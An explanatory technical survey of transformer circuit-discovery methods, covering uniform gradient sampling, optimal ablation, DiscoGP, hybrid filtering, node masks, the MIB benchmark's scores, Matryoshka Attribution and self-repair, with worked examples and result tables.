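They object that an ordinary continuous gate tends to settle at whatever value minimizes the loss, instead of at 0 or 1. In the earlier one-gate example, the loss is L(z) = 3 − 3z + 2z², and gradient descent stops at z = 0.75. But a circuit can only use the closed gate (z = 0), with a loss of 3, or the open gate (z = 1), with a loss of 2.

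Li and Janson instead train a probability θ for each edge and minimise the average loss over random circuits, each of which includes every edge with its own probability. The slope of this average with respect to one edge's θ is

average of [ loss with the edge − loss without it ],

over the prompts and over random choices for all the other edges. Measuring this directly would take two runs of the model for each of the 32,491 edges at every step. Score-function estimation covers all the edges at once, but its estimates were poor, because most of the variation in the loss comes from the other edges.

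The remedy comes from basic calculus. If L(α) is the loss when one edge has the gate value α and everything else stays fixed, then

L(1) − L(0) = ∫ L′(α) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1.

The integral equals the average slope over α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One backward pass at a random α therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between keeping and removing the edge. In the example, the slope is −3 + 4α. A draw of 0.9 gives 0.6 and a draw of 0.2 gives −2.2, but the average over all draws is 2 − 3 = −1. Training on these slopes opens the gate fully. EAP-IG uses the same identity when it averages gradients between two prompts, but in the intact model, whereas here the other edges are randomly open or closed.

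A backward pass gives slopes for all the edges together, but the identity is exact only when a single edge is partly open and all the others are at 0 or 1. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) accepts some bias and lets many edges be partly open at once. Each edge has a trainable number a, and each step works as follows:

1. Compute θ = sigmoid(a) and w = θ(1 − θ).
2. With probability w, draw the gate uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise set it to 1 or 0, so that the overall probabilities are θ − w/2 for 1 and 1 − θ − w/2 for 0.
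3. Close every gate on an edge that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output.
4. Run the model and compute the slope of the loss for each partly open gate.
5. Average each edge's slopes over the draws in which its gate was partly open, add the slope of the sparsity penalty, and update a.

An edge with θ = 0.5 is partly open in 25% of draws, and one with θ = 0.95 in fewer than 5%. Edges with intermediate θ are therefore measured most often, while those with θ near 0 or 1 rarely interfere with the measurement of others. The approximation is weakest at the start, because every a begins at 1, which makes w about 0.197, so the first draws leave roughly 6,400 edges partly open. Step 3 removes the useless edges that Edge Pruning can leave in a circuit. The penalty is also up to 50% larger for edges at components that have few other edges left, which favours circuits with fewer components.

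Hard concrete gates also average slopes at random gate values, and Li and Janson argue that this explains their success better than the L0 penalty does. But they weight the slopes unevenly. At log α = 3, the slope at a gate value near 1 counts about 16 times as much as the slope at a gate value near 0, and the weighted average in the example is about −0.3 instead of −1. Training still moves the gate in the right direction, but if the loss rose more steeply near 1, the average could change sign.

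On IOI with counterfactual ablation, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220 from the full model. ACDC needed about 800 edges to match that divergence, and its best circuit of similar size had a KL divergence of about 0.42. UGS also beat EAP and hard concrete edge masks at every circuit size on both IOI and Greater-Than, with each of four kinds of ablation. The comparison with hard concrete masks is the most informative, because both methods gate the same edges. Li and Janson wrote their own hard concrete baseline, but they also ran the Edge Pruning code, which did no better.

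The choice of threshold also hardly mattered for UGS, because nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 by the end of training. Many hard concrete gates, by contrast, were still undecided after 10,000 batches, with parameters near zero.

### Optimal ablation

The second change is to the value that replaces a removed component or edge, and it aims to limit spoofing, the damage that misleading information in this value can do. Suppose that a model uses one head to identify which of two names is repeated, and then gives that name a probability of 1. Without the head's information, it should give each name a probability of 0.5, and the resulting KL divergence of 0.69 reflects the loss of that information. If the replacement value instead comes from a prompt where the other name is repeated, the model gives the wrong name a probability of 1, and spoofing makes the KL divergence infinite.

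Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D( M(x) ‖ M(x, a) ).

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, and M(x, a) is its output when the component always produces a. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output.

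The constant a* is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. This is also true of zeros and means, and resample ablation draws its values independently of the prompt. None of these three methods can do less damage on average than a*, which is the constant with the lowest average loss. Zeros and means are also constants, and the average loss from random replacements is an average of the losses from different constants. Li and Janson therefore attribute all the extra damage from these methods to spoofing. The argument does not cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement values depend on the prompt.

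They ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI:

| Ablation | Average loss per component | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

By this definition, spoofing therefore makes up nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation for the median component. Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same result for the median component, and their rankings of all the components have a correlation of 0.907. Their averages still differ by a factor of eight, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap.

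For circuits, optimal ablation gives each component a single constant, which it sends along all its removed edges at every token position except the first. In GPT-2 small, this is about 19,200 trained numbers. ACDC and EAP can't search with optimal ablation, because the best constants depend on which edges the circuit keeps, and retraining them for every candidate would take too long. Mask training can update the gates and constants together. It updates a constant only through fully closed gates, because a partly open gate would train the constant to work when mixed with the component's real output.

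At 1,000 edges on IOI, circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Optimal ablation also needs no altered prompts, which are hard to construct for some tasks. To study the effect of "not", for example, a researcher might compare "Paris is a city in" with "Paris is not a city in". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so a position-by-position replacement would match unrelated words.

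### Do tuned constants flatter a circuit?

Training the constants to make a circuit succeed could make the circuit look better than it is. A constant can supply whatever all the prompts have in common, such as a general push towards names, so the circuit doesn't need the components that normally provide it. The circuit still has to compute whatever differs between prompts, such as whether the answer is "John" or "Mary".

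A constant could also activate a mechanism that the model normally doesn't use. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but consider it small for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Their main test case weakens this argument, since the hand-found IOI circuit includes backup heads that take over when the main ones fail.

They compared trained circuits with random ones to test whether constants can create behaviour from unrelated parts. The random circuits had 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for Greater-Than. The table shows the KL divergence from the full model.

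| Task | Circuit | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Random | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| IOI | Trained with UGS | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than | Random | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
| Greater-Than | Trained with UGS | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

Tuned constants help random IOI circuits, but the result of 2.723 is still far worse than choosing randomly between the two names. To save time, this test tuned the constants for 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000. A smaller check suggested that random circuits would gain little from more training. The shorter tuning may explain why optimal ablation does not have the lowest loss for trained circuits on Greater-Than.

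The test makes it unlikely that constants can create the behaviour from arbitrary edges, but random edges are a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would be to train both the mask and the constants on a model with shuffled weights, as Conmy and colleagues did with subnetwork probing. Testing random circuits also doesn't measure how much the constants help a nearly complete circuit.

With optimal ablation, the best trained circuits had 29% lower loss than the hand-found circuit of the same size on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. With the other kinds of ablation, trained circuits had 84–85% lower loss on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than, despite being smaller than the hand-found ones. Li and Janson take this as evidence that optimal ablation is a more accurate way to evaluate circuits, since the hand-found circuits came from careful study of the mechanism. But the constants are tuned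 for the hand-found circuits too, and may be compensating for components that researchers missed.

Haider and colleagues prefer altered prompts because, they argue, pruning with zeros or means may find a new way to do the task, whereas an altered prompt pushes the model towards a different answer. A constant chosen to help the circuit is an even weaker test of the circuit than a mean.

### DiscoGP: masks on weights and edges together

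Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue the opposite, that altered prompts are too lenient. On IOI, they compared the vectors that edges carried on original and altered prompts. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 (1 means the same direction), versus 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. They conclude that removed edges still carry much of the task's information, so they replace those edges' values with zeros instead.

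The similarity alone doesn't prove this, because the names could be a small part of the vector that later components read precisely. But it shows how much a circuit receives from outside when researchers test it with altered prompts.

Their method, DiscoGP, puts a gate on every edge and every weight, except in the embedding and output layers. Each gate has a trainable number l and a temperature τ:

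s = sigmoid( (l + noise) / τ ), and the gate is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The noise has the same distribution as in the hard concrete gate. The forward pass uses the 0-or-1 value, and the backward pass uses the slope of s, a form of straight-through estimation. The model therefore never runs with half-open gates, but the gradient is biased. Each gate is open with probability sigmoid(l) at any temperature, so the average of these probabilities is exactly the expected share of open gates.

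Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the circuit gives to the full model's top answer.
- The completeness loss flips every gate, so that only the parts outside the circuit remain, and compares their output with an even spread over the K possible answers. It equals −(1/K) Σ ln p(k). With two names, it is 0.69 if the remaining parts give each name 0.5, and 1.20 if they give one name 0.9 and the other 0.1.
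- The sparsity loss is the expected share of open weight gates plus the expected share of open edge gates.

The completeness loss adds a test of necessity to the search. In Conmy and colleagues' OR-gate example, a mask that keeps only one of the two heads leaves the other able to perform the task. The completeness loss penalises this smaller circuit, which the other losses reward.

After training, a graph search removes parts with no connection to the input or the output. The results below are for GPT-2 small, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. Agreement prompts test grammar, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", and fact prompts test knowledge, such as a country's capital.

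| Task | Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Circuit's accuracy | Accuracy without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | ACDC | 100% | 3.02% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 2.87% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP, both | 3.08% | 2.98% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| IOI | ACDC | 100% | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
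| IOI | DiscoGP, both | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Facts | ACDC | 100% | 2.55% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Facts | DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 3.15% | 96.6% | 0.3% |
| Facts | DiscoGP, both | 3.25% | 2.09% | 98.5% | 0.3% |

DiscoGP's circuits work almost perfectly on their own, but the comparison with ACDC is uneven. ACDC chose its edges using altered prompts, so its circuits can leave out anything that the original and altered prompts both supply. Testing the circuits with zeros removes that shared information. The result shows that ACDC's circuits can't run alone, but it doesn't show that their edges are wrong.

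The last column is also hard to interpret. On IOI, removing ACDC's circuit lowers accuracy to chance, as removing DiscoGP's does, even though ACDC's circuit can't do the task. Setting important-looking parts to zero may simply break the model, and the table has no control that removes a random set of the same size. On agreement, if accuracy compares only the right and wrong forms for each prompt, a score of 21% or 26% is well below chance. The remaining parts must then still carry information about the answer, because they usually rank the wrong form higher.

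Yu and colleagues judge circuits by accuracy because, they argue, KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. When Haider and colleagues reran DiscoGP on IOI, its circuit chose the right name over the wrong one 93.1% of the time but had a KL divergence of 6.687, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning. If the full model gave the right name a probability of 1, a divergence of 6.687 would mean that the circuit typically gave it about 0.1%. Haider and colleagues caution that DiscoGP's use of zeros limits the comparison, but a circuit that can rank two names may still imitate the full model poorly.

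Masking single weights also doesn't make the circuit much simpler to describe. Each hidden neuron in a GPT-2 MLP block has 768 incoming weights. If a mask kept 2% of them independently at random, the chance of removing all 768 would be about one in five million. In the rerun on IOI, DiscoGP's mask left every hidden MLP neuron with at least some of its weights.

### Filtering the edges first

A fast attribution method can reduce the number of edges before the slower mask training begins. EAP suits this role because, as Syed and colleagues found, it is better at discarding unimportant edges than at ranking important ones. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (HAP). They run EAP with a generous threshold, use its scores to set the starting values of log α, and then train with Edge Pruning.

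They tested it on IOI in GPT-2 small at about 94% sparsity, which leaves roughly 1,950 edges. Accuracy here means agreement with the circuit found by hand.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

HAP takes 46% less time and gives a circuit of about the same quality. Gu and colleagues don't explain why it is faster. They use Edge Pruning's published settings, which fix the number of training steps, so a better starting point alone wouldn't shorten a run. The program would also have to skip the discarded edges or stop early.

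Gu and colleagues also claim that HAP preserves components that earlier methods overlook, such as the S-inhibition heads, which stop later heads from copying the repeated name in an IOI prompt. EAP scores these heads low because they work together with others, and it loses some of them at high sparsity, while HAP keeps all four. But the comparison doesn't include Edge Pruning alone, which may keep them too. If so, HAP keeps the heads because of its mask training, and the filter only avoids removing them. A more aggressive filter could remove important edges, since EAP can undervalue them, as it did with the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block on subject–verb agreement. Gu and colleagues did not tune their threshold and tested only IOI.

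*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) also filters the edges first, but it uses no soft gates. EAP-IG selects 3,000 edges, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning removes edges from that set in steps. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. The reward increases as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Each edge is either kept or removed at every step, so there is no rounding gap. The main attraction is that the policy can be reused. After training on twelve variants of three tasks, and a short further training run on each new task, it found circuits for seven other tasks with faithfulness from 0.89 to nearly 1, where 1 matches the full model. But ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten tasks compared. On IOI, ACDC kept 211 edges and the policy kept 1,123, although the policy's circuit was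 more faithful, at 0.96 against 0.90. The initial training took about 600,000 runs of the model, and each new task took about 40,000 more, compared with at most 20,000 for an ACDC search, so Khadka does not claim that the method saves computation overall.

### Masks on nodes, from blocks down to neurons

Haider and colleagues save memory by gating nodes rather than edges. A closed node sends its altered-prompt output to every later component, so the model can keep an ordinary running total instead of Edge Pruning's separate sums. The saved memory lets them use much smaller nodes. Their 55,465 hard concrete gates for GPT-2 small cover whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, and single neurons in both kinds of block. Closing a block or head also closes everything inside it, much as in CoFi.

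The loss combines the KL divergence, the expected L0 and a term that penalises the circuit unless the right answer leads the wrong one by a set margin. The method rescales the L0 penalty for each type of gate, so that the many neurons don't outweigh the few blocks. When training ends, every gate more likely than not to be non-zero becomes 1. This can be a large jump with hard concrete gates, because a gate right at the cutoff would have a value of only about 0.10 under Louizos and colleagues' rule.

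| Task | Method | Heads kept, of 144 | MLP blocks kept, of 12 | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 82 | 12 | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| IOI | Node masks | 34 | 6 | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Gendered pronoun | Edge Pruning | 40 | 12 | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| Gendered pronoun | Node masks | 32 | 3 | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Greater-Than | Edge Pruning | 36 | 12 | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| Greater-Than | Node masks | 9 | 6 | 0.048 | 99.2% |

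On Greater-Than, the node mask keeps far fewer components and is almost as faithful. Even if every surviving node is connected to every later one, the circuit has only about 260 edges, fewer than Edge Pruning's. On the other two tasks, accuracy is about the same but the KL divergence is roughly three to five times as high. Some of the removed components therefore affect the model's output, even if they rarely change its answer.

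The node masks used 6.3 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 33.4 for Edge Pruning, 17.6 for DiscoGP and 72.8 for EAP. EAP's figure is high because the test loaded all the prompts as one batch, which the method doesn't require. The reported times are 350 seconds for node masks and 2,756 for Edge Pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues published the same Edge Pruning time for an H100, but Haider and colleagues ran their own experiments on a slower A100 and used H100s only for some baselines. If they copied the figure, the speeds are not strictly comparable. The memory saving let Haider and colleagues search Llama 3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on a single 40-gigabyte GPU.

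Finer gates remove more of the model but also leave more parts to explain. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has only six MLP blocks, but these contain 9,735 active hidden neurons. The mask also doesn't show which of the remaining parts feed into which. To recover some of this structure, Haider and colleagues trained edge masks on the remaining nodes. In a separate IOI run, the share of edges kept fell from 6.6% to 2.9%, KL divergence fell from 0.644 to 0.626, and accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. Training the edge masks needed only 1.3 gigabytes of extra memory because so few nodes were left.

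## One ranking for circuits of every size, 2025 to 2026

The mask studies of 2024 used different tasks, replacement values and circuit sizes, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), whose circuit track scores every method at ten circuit sizes. Attribution methods can easily produce circuits of all ten sizes, because they rank all the edges and a researcher can cut the ranking anywhere, but a trained mask marks the edges of only one circuit. In September 2026 a method that trains a ranking directly took first place on the benchmark, and a month later another group questioned what its score measured.

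### The benchmark's tasks and models

The circuit track has four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic ("What is the sum of 13 and 25?"), multiple-choice questions about colours whose answer appears in the prompt, and school science questions from ARC, which has an easy part and a harder one. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, so it is tested only on IOI. This leaves twelve task–model pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately.

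Each prompt comes with a fixed altered version, because the alteration partly defines the task. On IOI, a third name replaces the repeated one, as in the experiments of Hanna and colleagues. Final scores come from a private test set whose IOI names and objects do not occur in the public data, so a circuit cannot score well just by working on particular names. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model, a small transformer, to implement a known IOI circuit so that they could check a method's edges against the known circuit.

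### Two scores from one curve

For a circuit C, the benchmark computes the faithfulness

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) ),

where m is the average logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the model. The method must supply circuits with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges. If C(k) is the circuit that keeps a share k, the two scores are

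CPR = ∫ f(C(k)) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C(k))| dk, from k = 0 to k = 1.

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0. Both are computed as areas under straight lines drawn between the ten measured points. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the right answer.

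Three invented rankings show how the scores behave.

| Ranking | f at sizes up to 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers nothing until every edge is in | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Matches the model at every size | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Doubles the model's logit difference | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Random rankings score close to the ranking in the first row. The third ranking has by far the best CPR, but its CMD is no better than the useless ranking's. A CPR well above 1 therefore indicates that the circuits overshoot the model.

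Both scores also depend mainly on large circuits. The ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the area is measured on a linear one, so the three largest sizes carry 85% of the weight and the five sizes up to 2% together carry only 3.4%. Most of the circuits described so far keep a few per cent of the edges or fewer, so a ranking could fail at every size a researcher would try to interpret, with little effect on either score.

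### Where trained masks stood in 2025

The only trained mask among the original entries was uniform gradient sampling (UGS), Li and Janson's method of training a probability for each edge. It ran out of memory on the larger models, even on an 80-gigabyte GPU with one prompt at a time, so it has results for only three of the pairs. The table compares it with EAP-IG, which scores edges from gradients averaged between the altered and original prompts, and with exact patching, which ablates each edge one at a time to measure its effect.

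| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen, colours: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| UGS | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

On IOI, UGS is about level with EAP-IG by CMD and far behind by CPR. The lower CPR doesn't count against UGS, because it learns to minimise the KL divergence from the model, and a series of circuits that imitates the model well should have a CPR near 1. On the colour questions, UGS is clearly less faithful than EAP-IG. On the transformer with a known circuit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, UGS scored 0.74, EAP-IG 0.71 and a slower variant of EAP-IG 0.81. Mueller and colleagues judged EAP-IG the best method across the whole benchmark.

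Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP-IG only approximates it. Because exact patching is slow, Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for it, which may explain part of the gap. The method also ignores interactions between edges.

### One mask, one size

To enter UGS at ten circuit sizes, they trained one mask per task and ranked the edges by its probabilities. A mask that has converged well is poorly suited to this. If UGS settles on 1% of the edges, those edges have probabilities near 1 and the rest have probabilities near 0. The order within each group depends on tiny differences that training does little to correct, so a circuit made from the top 0.2% or 10% of this ranking may be poor.

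The obvious remedy is to train a separate mask for each size, and the benchmark accepts such entries. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, tried this on whole heads and MLP blocks with a simple sigmoid mask with an L1 penalty, and with Node Pruning, which applies the recipe of Edge Pruning to components. The sweeps took about 50 times as much training as their own method. A Node Pruning sweep took eight or nine runs of 3,000 steps each, which is 48 to 54 times the single run of 500 steps that their method needed. Repeating the training accounts for a factor of eight or nine, and the longer runs account for a factor of six.

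A single ranking also forces circuits to be nested, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Separate masks don't have this restriction, and the best circuits of different sizes may not be nested. Suppose that component A alone recovers 60% of a behaviour, while B and C recover nothing alone but all of it together, and A with either of them recovers 70%. The best circuit of size one is A and the best of size two is B with C, so no single ranking can produce both.

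The sweeps suggest that this rarely matters for whole components. On average, a larger sigmoid mask contained 97% of the components in a smaller, separately trained one, compared with 90% for Node Pruning. Edges offer many more interchangeable routes through the model, so edge masks may be less nested.

### A random budget at every step

Matryoshka Attribution, or MAttr, trains one score per edge, starting from zero. With N edges, each training step works as follows:

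1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1.
2. Find the number c for which the values sigmoid(sᵢ + c) add up to k, where sᵢ is the score of edge i.
3. Use these values as the masks, and mix each edge's original and altered values accordingly.
4. Run the model and change the scores in the direction that increases the logit difference.

The sum in step 2 rises steadily with c, so a program can find c by repeatedly halving an interval. For three edges with scores of 2, 0 and −1, the masks are:

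| Score | Mask at k = 1 (c = −1.24) | Mask at k = 2 (c = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

A larger budget opens every mask further but never changes their order. The budget fixes the sum of the masks, so training needs no sparsity penalty with a λ to tune, no target to raise gradually and no multipliers that can overshoot. Once k is drawn, the masks are deterministic. The method therefore avoids several of the training problems that Gale and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues met, although the learning rate still needs tuning.

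The masks in the table are far from 0 or 1. Training can bring them closer by spreading the scores out. For example, scores of 20, 0 and −10 would give masks of almost exactly 1, 0 and 0 at k = 1. The benchmark tests only circuits with fully open or closed edges, so its results include any effect of rounding the trained masks. This effect appears to be small. When Arora and colleagues ran the model with hard masks during training and used the soft ones only for the gradient, the average CPR for edges on the validation set was 6.88, compared with 6.59 for the ordinary version.

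The fixed budget makes the edges compete. If gᵢ is the slope of the logit difference with respect to the mask mᵢ, plain gradient ascent changes the score of edge i in proportion to

mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) · (gᵢ − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average of all the slopes, weighted by mᵢ(1 − mᵢ). Suppose that the slopes for the three edges at k = 1 are 1, 3 and 0. Then ḡ is about 1.55 and the changes are −0.12, +0.25 and −0.13, multiplied by the learning rate. The first edge loses score although it helps, because the same share of the budget would do more good on the second. The factor mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) is largest for masks near 0.5, so a step mostly reorders the edges close to the cut-off. Since the budget changes from step to step, the cut-off moves through the whole ranking.

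The method depends on this competition. When Arora and colleagues blocked the gradient through c, which removes ḡ from the formula, the average CPR for whole components fell from 2.06 to 1.39.

### Why the first step is gradient attribution

At the start all the scores are zero, so every mask equals k/N. Call this fraction t. The model then runs with every edge at the same point between its altered and its original value, and the average change to a score over all budgets is proportional to

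∫ t(1 − t) · ( gᵢ(t) − ḡ(t) ) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1,

apart from an error that shrinks as N grows. The slope gᵢ(t) is the score that edge attribution patching would give the edge at that point, and the integral averages it along a path from the altered run to the original one, as integrated gradients do. The factor t(1 − t) gives the middle of the path the most weight, and subtracting the average leaves the ranking unchanged. The path differs slightly from EAP-IG's, because EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and MAttr blends the values on the edges.

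One step of MAttr with plain gradient descent therefore gives, on average, a gradient attribution. But with Adam at its usual settings, which produced most of the published results, the first step keeps little more than the sign of each gradient.

From the second step on, the masks differ from one another, and the slopes come from a model in which high-ranking edges are mostly open and low-ranking ones mostly closed. Each edge's score therefore reflects the state of the others. For whole components, the average CPR on the validation set was 1.31 for gradient attribution with randomly sampled points on the path, 1.33 for MAttr without learning, and 2.06 for full MAttr, so almost all of MAttr's advantage over gradient attribution comes from repeated updating.

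### What a score of 5.6 means

On the private test set, the edge version of MAttr has an average CPR of 5.6, and the next best entry has 1.95. Arora and colleagues reported these figures from the official leaderboard in September 2026.

CPR is an average of f over circuit sizes, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits' margin in favour of the right answer is, on average, 5.6 times the model's. On GPT-2 small's IOI task the validation score was 10.59. If the model's logit difference were 3 on the original prompts and 0 on the altered ones, these circuits would have an average logit difference of about 32, so they do not reproduce the model's behaviour in any ordinary sense.

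The training objective explains this. MAttr is trained to increase the logit difference without limit, whereas UGS and the original Edge Pruning are trained to match the model's output. Conmy and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a search for the largest logit difference favors dropping components that push against the right answer. Edge masks make this much easier than component masks, because they can keep a component's helpful connections and cut its harmful ones. For whole components on the same task, MAttr's CPR was only 1.83. The ranking still identifies edges that support the right answer, which is the purpose Mueller and colleagues gave CPR, but it does not show how the intact model balances those edges against the rest.

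### Compactness

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards overshooting and gives small circuits little weight, and they propose a second measure. Let a(k) be the share of prompts on which a circuit of size k gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. Compactness is the average of a(k) over the ten sizes on a logarithmic scale:

compactness = Σ (ln kⱼ₊₁ − ln kⱼ) · ( a(kⱼ) + a(kⱼ₊₁) ) / 2, divided by ln k₁₀ − ln k₁.

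On this scale, the five sizes up to 2% carry half of the weight, whereas they carry 3.4% in CPR. A circuit gains nothing by overshooting, because each prompt counts as right or wrong regardless of the margin. For the same reason, compactness measures how a circuit resembles the model only in its choice between two answers.

The next table gives results for edges on the public validation set. The averages cover all twelve task–model pairs. In the last row, the random budget is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits come up more often in training.

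| Method | Average CPR | Average compactness | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | GPT-2, IOI: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.93 | 2.02 | 0.90 |
| UGS | three pairs only | three pairs only | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Edge Pruning, 99% target | 2.53 | 0.56 | 3.17 | 0.56 |
| MAttr | 6.59 | 0.83 | 10.59 | 0.74 |
| MAttr, logarithmic budgets | 6.29 | 0.92 | 10.19 | 0.96 |

The large lead in CPR disappears. Standard MAttr is less compact than EAP-IG, a method that needs no training, and the version with logarithmic budgets only matches it. On GPT-2's IOI task, the standard version is also less compact than UGS. It may need longer training there, since ten times as many steps raised its compactness from 0.74 to 0.96. But that takes 50,000 steps, which removes much of the saving in training steps over a sweep.

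Edge Pruning's low compactness shows how turning one mask into a ranking lowers the score. A ranking would score 0.62 if its circuits failed at sizes up to 1% of the edges and worked at every larger size, and 0.50 if they worked only from 5%. Edge Pruning scored 0.56, about what one would expect if its mask, trained to keep 1% of the edges, could not order the edges inside its own circuit. This score is little evidence of the circuit's quality at the size for which the mask was trained. The table includes no sweep in which Edge Pruning trains a separate mask for each size, so it does not compare MAttr with such masks. Arora and colleagues did run these sweeps for Node Pruning, which masks whole components, and MAttr's average lead in test CPR shrank from 0.44 to 0.21.

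### Self-repair

To compute all these scores, researchers keep a circuit and ablate everything else. They can also ablate the circuit and see what the rest of the model does, but models often compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, for example, certain heads copy the right name to the output, and when researchers ablate those heads, backup heads take over part of their work.

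Suppose a primary head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds nothing while the primary is active but 2.5 when the primary is ablated. Ablating only the primary lowers the logit difference by 0.5, and ablating only the backup does not change it. Scoring heads one at a time therefore makes the primary look nearly unimportant, even though it contributes all 3 in the intact model. Ablating both heads lowers the logit difference by 3.

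Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured this in the IOI circuit in *Slaying the Hydra*. The primary name-copying heads had an effect of 0.14 when patched alone with values from altered prompts, while the backups had an effect of 0.74. Pure backups would have scored about zero, so these heads must also contribute in the intact model. Even so, earlier studies of the circuit would suggest the opposite ranking.

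Their correction comes from the philosophy of causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw the bottle would have broken anyway, so a simple comparison gives her throw no effect. If one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle survives without her throw and her effect returns. In a model, the facts held fixed are the outputs of later components, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these components witnesses. For a set of heads M and a set of witnesses W, the effect is

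effect = Y(M original, W original) − Y(M altered, W original),

where Y is the logit difference on the original prompt, and "original" and "altered" say which prompt's values the heads carry. All the other components recompute their outputs as usual. In the numerical example, pinning the backup at its usual output of zero raises the primary's effect from 0.5 to 3. In the real circuit, averaging over different choices of witnesses gave the primary heads 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

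### How JuntaLearner trains its ranking

There are far too many combinations of heads and witnesses to test them all, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a distribution over them. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives each attention head a trainable number θ. It does not mask edges, so it can't show which connections carry a head's influence. At each step it adds independent random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every θ and selects the k heads with the highest totals. For k = 1 this selects head i with probability

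exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ).

If three heads have scores of 2, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. MAttr's masks would leave all three heads partly open, whereas JuntaLearner patches one completely and leaves the other two unpatched. The gradient passes through a smooth approximation of this selection, which is a form of straight-through estimation.

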